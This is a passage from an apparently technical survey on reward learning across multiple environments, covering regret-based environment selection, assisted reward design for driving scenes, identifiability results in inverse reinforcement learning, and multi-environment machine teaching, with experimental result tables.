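Regret(π, r, e) is how much π loses in e if r is the true reward function, and E averages over the posterior. This quantity is the maximin Bayesian regret. The learner here averages over reward functions and takes the worst case over environments, whereas Regan and Boutilier took the worst case over reward functions in one environment.

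Suppose C contains three versions of the delivery robot's building, and every value in the robot's original reward ranges is equally likely:

| Version of the building | Best choice on current beliefs | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Everything open | Courtyard | 0.04 |
| Courtyard door diverts the robot into the workshop half the time | Hall | 0.01 |
| Hall and courtyard closed | Boiler room | 0.34 |

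The learner closes the hall and the courtyard and watches whether the person goes through the workshop or the boiler room. A policy-targeted rule applied only to the open building gave both rooms a score of zero.

Under the formula, an environment where nobody can achieve anything scores close to zero because every policy does equally badly there, so the learner has little reason to use a demonstration on it. The rule is also policy-targeted, so the learner ignores rewards that don't affect any decision in C.

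Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if the maximin Bayesian regret is zero, optimizing the posterior mean reward function gives an optimal policy in every environment in C. This follows because a policy's return is its visitation frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so its average return over the posterior equals its return under the mean reward function. The best policy for the mean reward function therefore has the lowest expected regret. If that regret is zero, the policy loses nothing under any reward function the learner still considers possible.

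The result extends Regan and Boutilier's proof of optimality from one environment to a set of environments C. It requires that the learner has not ruled out the true reward function and that the distribution of starting states stays fixed. An environment outside C can still cause a loss.

### Three goals in a maze

In the clearest demonstration of the method, the expert earned a reward of 1 for reaching any of three goal squares in a maze and −1 for stepping on lava. Because later rewards counted for less, the expert always went to the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, that was the goal in the top right corner, so repeated demonstrations could never reveal the other two.

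The learner could add, remove or move obstacles, but could not move the goals or the lava. It saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes it had located all three goals and every strip of lava. In a second layout, it again found all the goals after three mazes, but only some of the lava.

Random obstacles worked much worse. Some random mazes had no route to a goal, so the learner learned nothing from demonstrations there. In many others, the expert could still reach the usual corner. In another test with eight random mazes, Kleine Buening and colleagues excluded obstacles near the start so that the expert could not be boxed in, but the learner still did not find all three goals.

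### Scores in altered environments

In larger tasks, the learner can't compute a posterior over neural reward functions, so it uses an approximation. It fits a separate reward function to the demonstrations from each environment and treats these functions as equally likely. It also fits one reward function to all the demonstrations together and uses it as a best guess. It then picks the environment where acting on the best guess would lose the most reward under the separate estimates. The optimality proof does not cover this approximation.

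Kleine Buening and colleagues tested it on a continuous maze and on simulated robots. For each task they made 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 different ones for testing, by adding walls to the maze or by changing gravity and the robots' bodies. Every learner received 50 demonstrations. One learner saw them all in the original environment, while two others saw them spread over five environments (ten in the maze), chosen either by regret or at random. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward function in every test environment. On their scale, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 that of an expert. The table gives average test scores with standard errors:

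| Task | Environments chosen by regret | Environments chosen at random | Original environment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Choosing environments by regret scored higher than using only the original environment in all four tasks. Its advantage over random choice is much less certain, because random choice did as well in Hopper and HalfCheetah, and the gap in the other two tasks was less than two standard errors of the difference. The results therefore support collecting demonstrations in several environments more strongly than they support choosing those environments by regret.

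The choice of environment may have mattered more in some tasks because of how the environments varied. A robot has to adapt to any change in gravity, so almost any altered version may be informative. But some mazes closely resembled the original, and in one the agent could not move at all. The regret-based learner avoided these mazes in all five runs, while random choice sometimes wasted demonstrations on them.

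More demonstrations in the original maze did not solve the problem. The expert there always collected the targets from right to left, and the learned reward function made that order part of the goal. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the reward function penalised the agent for collecting the others. With chosen environments, the score in the demonstration mazes rose steadily and levelled off at about 65 after 25 demonstrations.

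In Swimmer, plain imitation did best. Behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state without learning a reward function, scored 130 ± 1 on the test environments, and GAIL, another imitation method, scored 110 ± 1. Scores above 100 mean that the copied movements worked better than those of experts trained in the altered environments. When a shift barely changes the best policy, copying the old policy is enough, and estimating a reward function only adds errors.

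The four-legged Ant gave a similar result for a different reason. The two imitation methods scored 69 and 75 in the test environments, while all three reward learners did worse than a random policy. The underlying reward-learning algorithm was already known to fail on this task, and it still failed with better environments.

### Driving scenes for a reward designer

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method requires a set of environments in which the learner should do well. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, consider a team that doesn't know where its system will be deployed but has a large development set of environments, such as recorded or simulated traffic scenes. Ellis and colleagues, by contrast, assume a known target domain.

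The person in He and Dragan's method is an engineer who, like Alice, writes a reward function by trial and error, one scene at a time. The learner interprets each version as inverse reward design does. Normally an engineer would happen upon a scene that exposes a mistake, perhaps after deployment. In this method, the learner looks for such scenes during development.

Ideally, the learner would choose the scenes e₁, …, eₙ to maximise the true return after deployment:

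max over e₁, …, eₙ of E[G(π(r̂, e), e)]

Here e is a random deployment environment, r̂ is a draw from the posterior after the engineer has worked on all n scenes, π(r̂, e) is the best policy for r̂ in e, and G is its return under the true reward function. The learner can't compute this because it doesn't know which deployment environments to average over. He and Dragan replace it with the standard reward-targeted rule, applied to scenes:

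e* = argmax I(r̃ ; r | e, D)

where r̃ is the reward function that the engineer would write after seeing e. They reason that a learner that knew the true reward function exactly would have no regret in any deployment environment. This aims for more than good behaviour requires, but it does not depend on a forecast.

They tested the rule on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane past two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward function had six features, including speed, distance from other cars and control effort. The development set contained about 274,000 arrangements of cars and cones, and the deployment set contained about 91,000, in which the other cars were closer on average. One rival method picked arrangements at random, and another picked the "hardest" ones, where the cars and cones were nearest.

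When a program took the engineer's place, the information-based scenes led to lower regret in deployment than either alternative (p < 0.05). This held whether the program revised one reward function to suit all the scenes so far or wrote a separate one for each new scene. The current reward function also tended to fail in the chosen scenes, although the formula does not measure failure. In one scene, the car crashed on a road with only two other cars. The hardest scenes were often repetitive, and earlier revisions had already dealt with their difficulties.

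He and Dragan then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design reward functions. Each expert had ten minutes to get to know the features. The study produced 36 designs, with four rounds for each combination of the three methods and three starting points. Nobody knew the experts' true reward functions, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules in deployment scenes, for example by colliding, leaving the road or accelerating too sharply. The information-based scenes led to the fewest violations on average.

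The experts also rated how well the car behaved in each proposed scene, and their ratings confirmed that the method was better at finding failures than the measure of difficulty. A search for rule violations would have missed some of the worst-rated scenes, because the car broke none of the seven rules in them. In three of these scenes, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

He and Dragan warn that the method works best when the development set includes everything that could happen in deployment. If deployment is drastically different and the development set is not enough to design a robust reward function, the robot can fail in unanticipated ways. Their experiment did not test this, because the other cars' positions came from a narrower range in deployment than in development. The shift made familiar situations more common but added no new kind of object or road.

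### When several environments identify the reward

Neither method guarantees that the learner will find the true reward function. Theoretical work shows when this is possible, assuming that the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the expert behaves in each environment.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study experts whose actions follow a version of the Boltzmann model. Such choices reveal how much better one action is than another, but a single environment still leaves a great deal open. For any function v over states, the reward function

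r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

makes the expert's policy π optimal, where λ measures how random the expert's choices are. With 100 states and five actions there are 500 rewards to find, and the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers. The other 100 are the values of v, which the learner can set however it likes.

This freedom is potential shaping that depends on the training dynamics P, like the shaping terms folded into state-action rewards earlier, so a second environment can reveal it. Cao and colleagues show that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics identify the reward function up to a constant. Two experts with different discount factors can also identify it up to a constant in one environment, if its dynamics are suitable.

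Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "sufficiently different" into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place two matrices side by side, I − γ₁P₁(a) and I − γ₂P₂(a), where I is the identity matrix and Pᵢ(a) holds the probabilities of moving between states in environment i. They stack the results for all actions. The reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of the whole matrix, the number of independent columns, is

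2|S| − 1

With 100 states, the rank must be 199. The test uses only the dynamics and discount factors, so a team can run it before anyone gives a demonstration. The environments don't always have to differ much. In a grid of 100 cells, replacing 40% of moves with random ones in one environment and 20% in the other was enough. If the team has only estimated the dynamics, small errors can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version of the test that allows for these errors.

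Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments can identify the reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, changes in a way that depends only on its own previous value. In the delivery robot example, if the person likes sunny days, sunshine adds the same amount to the return of every policy in every building, so no behaviour can reveal that preference. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the robot can't affect the weather.

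It is often more useful to know whether the reward function will work in one particular new environment. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward function compatible with two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would narrow down the reward no further. This condition also depends only on the dynamics and discount factors, so a team could use it to find out which planned environments the existing demonstrations already cover.

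One test of this used a grid where wind pushed the agent around. The wind made the reward function unidentifiable, but demonstrations under four different wind patterns were enough for the learner to find an optimal policy under any other pattern. Another test modeled a company deciding how much to invest. Demonstrations in two mildly volatile economies carried over to a third, whose shocks were 15 times as large as those in the more volatile of the two. When the learner was also told that the reward was a weighted sum of three accounting figures, it could identify the reward function exactly.

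Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner design the tasks. In each state, the person either stays or moves to a reference state with a reward of 0, and the learner adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. The person's choice shows whether the state's own reward is above or below a threshold, much like an answer to one of Regan and Boutilier's bound queries. If all the rewards lie between −1 and 1, the learner can estimate each to within 0.01 from seven demonstrations, however many states there are.

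That number is small because each demonstration contains a choice for every state. With 900 states, seven demonstrations involve nearly 6,300 choices. Even with Amin and colleagues' efficient result, a real person would therefore still have to make many choices to teach the whole reward function.

They also consider an agent that can't choose its tasks. It acts as well as it can, and the person corrects it with a demonstration only when its loss exceeds a tolerance ε. If the reward depends on d unknown numbers, their method needs at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) corrections, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No method can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε). Neither bound depends on how many environments the agent encounters. But the person corrects the agent only after it makes a mistake, which may be unacceptable if one mistake can do serious damage.

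All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert behaves or can observe enough to work it out. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where the learner has only estimates. It starts from the set of all reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal, and analyses how errors in estimating that policy and the dynamics distort the set. It then analyses how those errors affect the policy the agent learns in a new environment, and uses the results to design a sampling method that takes the transfer into account.

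### Choosing environments and feedback together

In these results, the expert provides only demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also allows comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. In its setting, a teacher who knows the true reward function decides what to show the learner.

When the teacher makes no mistakes, each piece of feedback establishes that one trajectory is at least as good as another, so it gives information about the reward only in the directions in which the two trajectories' features differ. Larian and colleagues prove that if a second environment contains a feature difference that the first can't produce, some wrong reward function fits every possible answer in the first environment and fails in the second. The office with equally noisy routes is an example of the first environment.

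The teaching method lists every constraint on the reward that any feedback in the training environments could provide. It picks the environment that supplies the most constraints, then keeps adding the one that supplies the most new constraints until it has covered the list. It then picks individual pieces of feedback in the same way.

Larian and colleagues tested the method on two families of 50 small grids, keeping ten in each family for testing. In one family, the learned reward function had zero regret on the test grids with every type of feedback. In the other, which contained lava, regret was close to zero. Regret was substantially higher when the same amount of feedback was picked at random across the training grids.

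The method needed few environments, averaging 4.3 grids in the first family and 5.5 in the second with demonstrations, and 6.3 and 7.5 with comparisons. Random selection used only slightly more, between 5.2 and 7.9, so the number of environments can't account for the difference in regret. The difference came from which environments and which feedback the teacher selected, but the experiment changed both together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

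The results are a best case for a learner that has to choose environments itself, because the teacher had the answer in advance and the simulated feedback contained no errors. Such a learner would have to estimate which environments will reveal something new, as the learners in the other two methods do.

The type of feedback also affects how many questions a wider set requires. In a small grid with two features, five demonstrations narrowed the reward much further than five comparisons, because a demonstration shows that the chosen action is better than every alternative at each step. Comparisons nearly caught up after 15 to 20 questions. With unlimited feedback, comparisons revealed the most, since they can also rank two options the expert would never choose, like Alice's rejected flights. Random comparisons were often useless in the lava grids because two random trajectories rarely differed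 in how much lava they touched.

### Worst case, average case and the cost of a wider set

Like Villin and colleagues' method, maximin regret does not account for how common each environment is, so the delivery robot's learner closes the hall and courtyard first even if such closures almost never happen. Suppose the learner instead multiplied each environment's expected regret by that environment's probability, and the only alternative was the open building. It would then choose the closed version first only if closures affected more than 10% of runs.

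Worst-case selection also does not account for how many environments an answer would help with. Suppose that in ten buildings the robot must choose between a quiet route and a short one, with an expected regret of 0.8 in each. In an eleventh building it must choose between carpet and tiles, with an expected regret of 1. With time for only one demonstration, maximin regret selects the eleventh building, which leaves an average regret of 0.73 over the 11 buildings. A demonstration in any of the other ten would settle the choice in all ten and leave an average of only 0.09. With time for two demonstrations, either first choice leads to zero regret, so the difference matters most when few questions can be asked.

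The argument for focusing on the worst case is strongest when nobody can estimate the probabilities or when a rare failure would be very harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues' results give it some support. In the continuous maze, the 25th-percentile score across test environments was 52 with chosen environments and 30 with random ones. In Swimmer, the figures were 53 and 36. But in Hopper and HalfCheetah, random choice was slightly ahead on this measure too. He and Dragan's information-based rule uses neither probabilities nor losses, and neither paper compares its rule with the other's. We would need an experiment with the same environments and the same form of feedback to tell which rule prepares an agent better.

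The number of questions need not grow with C. Amin and colleagues' bounds depend on the number of unknowns in the reward function, and Larian and colleagues' teacher covered 40 training grids with demonstrations in about five of them. An extra environment requires more answers only if it makes the agent's choice depend on something the person has not yet revealed. For example, an office building with one quiet corridor might require another question, but a hundred more buildings with equally noisy corridors would not.

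Computation grows with the number of candidate environments, because the learner has to plan in each of them before choosing one. For each candidate, Kleine Buening and colleagues' large-scale method trains one policy for the best guess of the reward and one for each separate reward estimate, and the number of estimates rises every round. Five rounds with five candidates each require 70 policies, and ten rounds with ten candidates each require 540. The five-round runs on simulated robots took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

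He and Dragan's learner compares 64 candidate scenes under 500 possible reward functions, so it must solve 32,000 planning problems for each proposal. This took about four minutes because the simple driving simulator could plan 500 trajectories at once. At the speed they measured for planning one trajectory at a time, the engineer would have waited about three and a half hours for the next scene.

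Both methods reduce computation by considering only a random sample of the available environments in each round. A small sample can miss a rare environment, such as the one in which both good rooms are closed. If these closures make up 1% of the development set, a sample of 64 will contain none of them about half the time.
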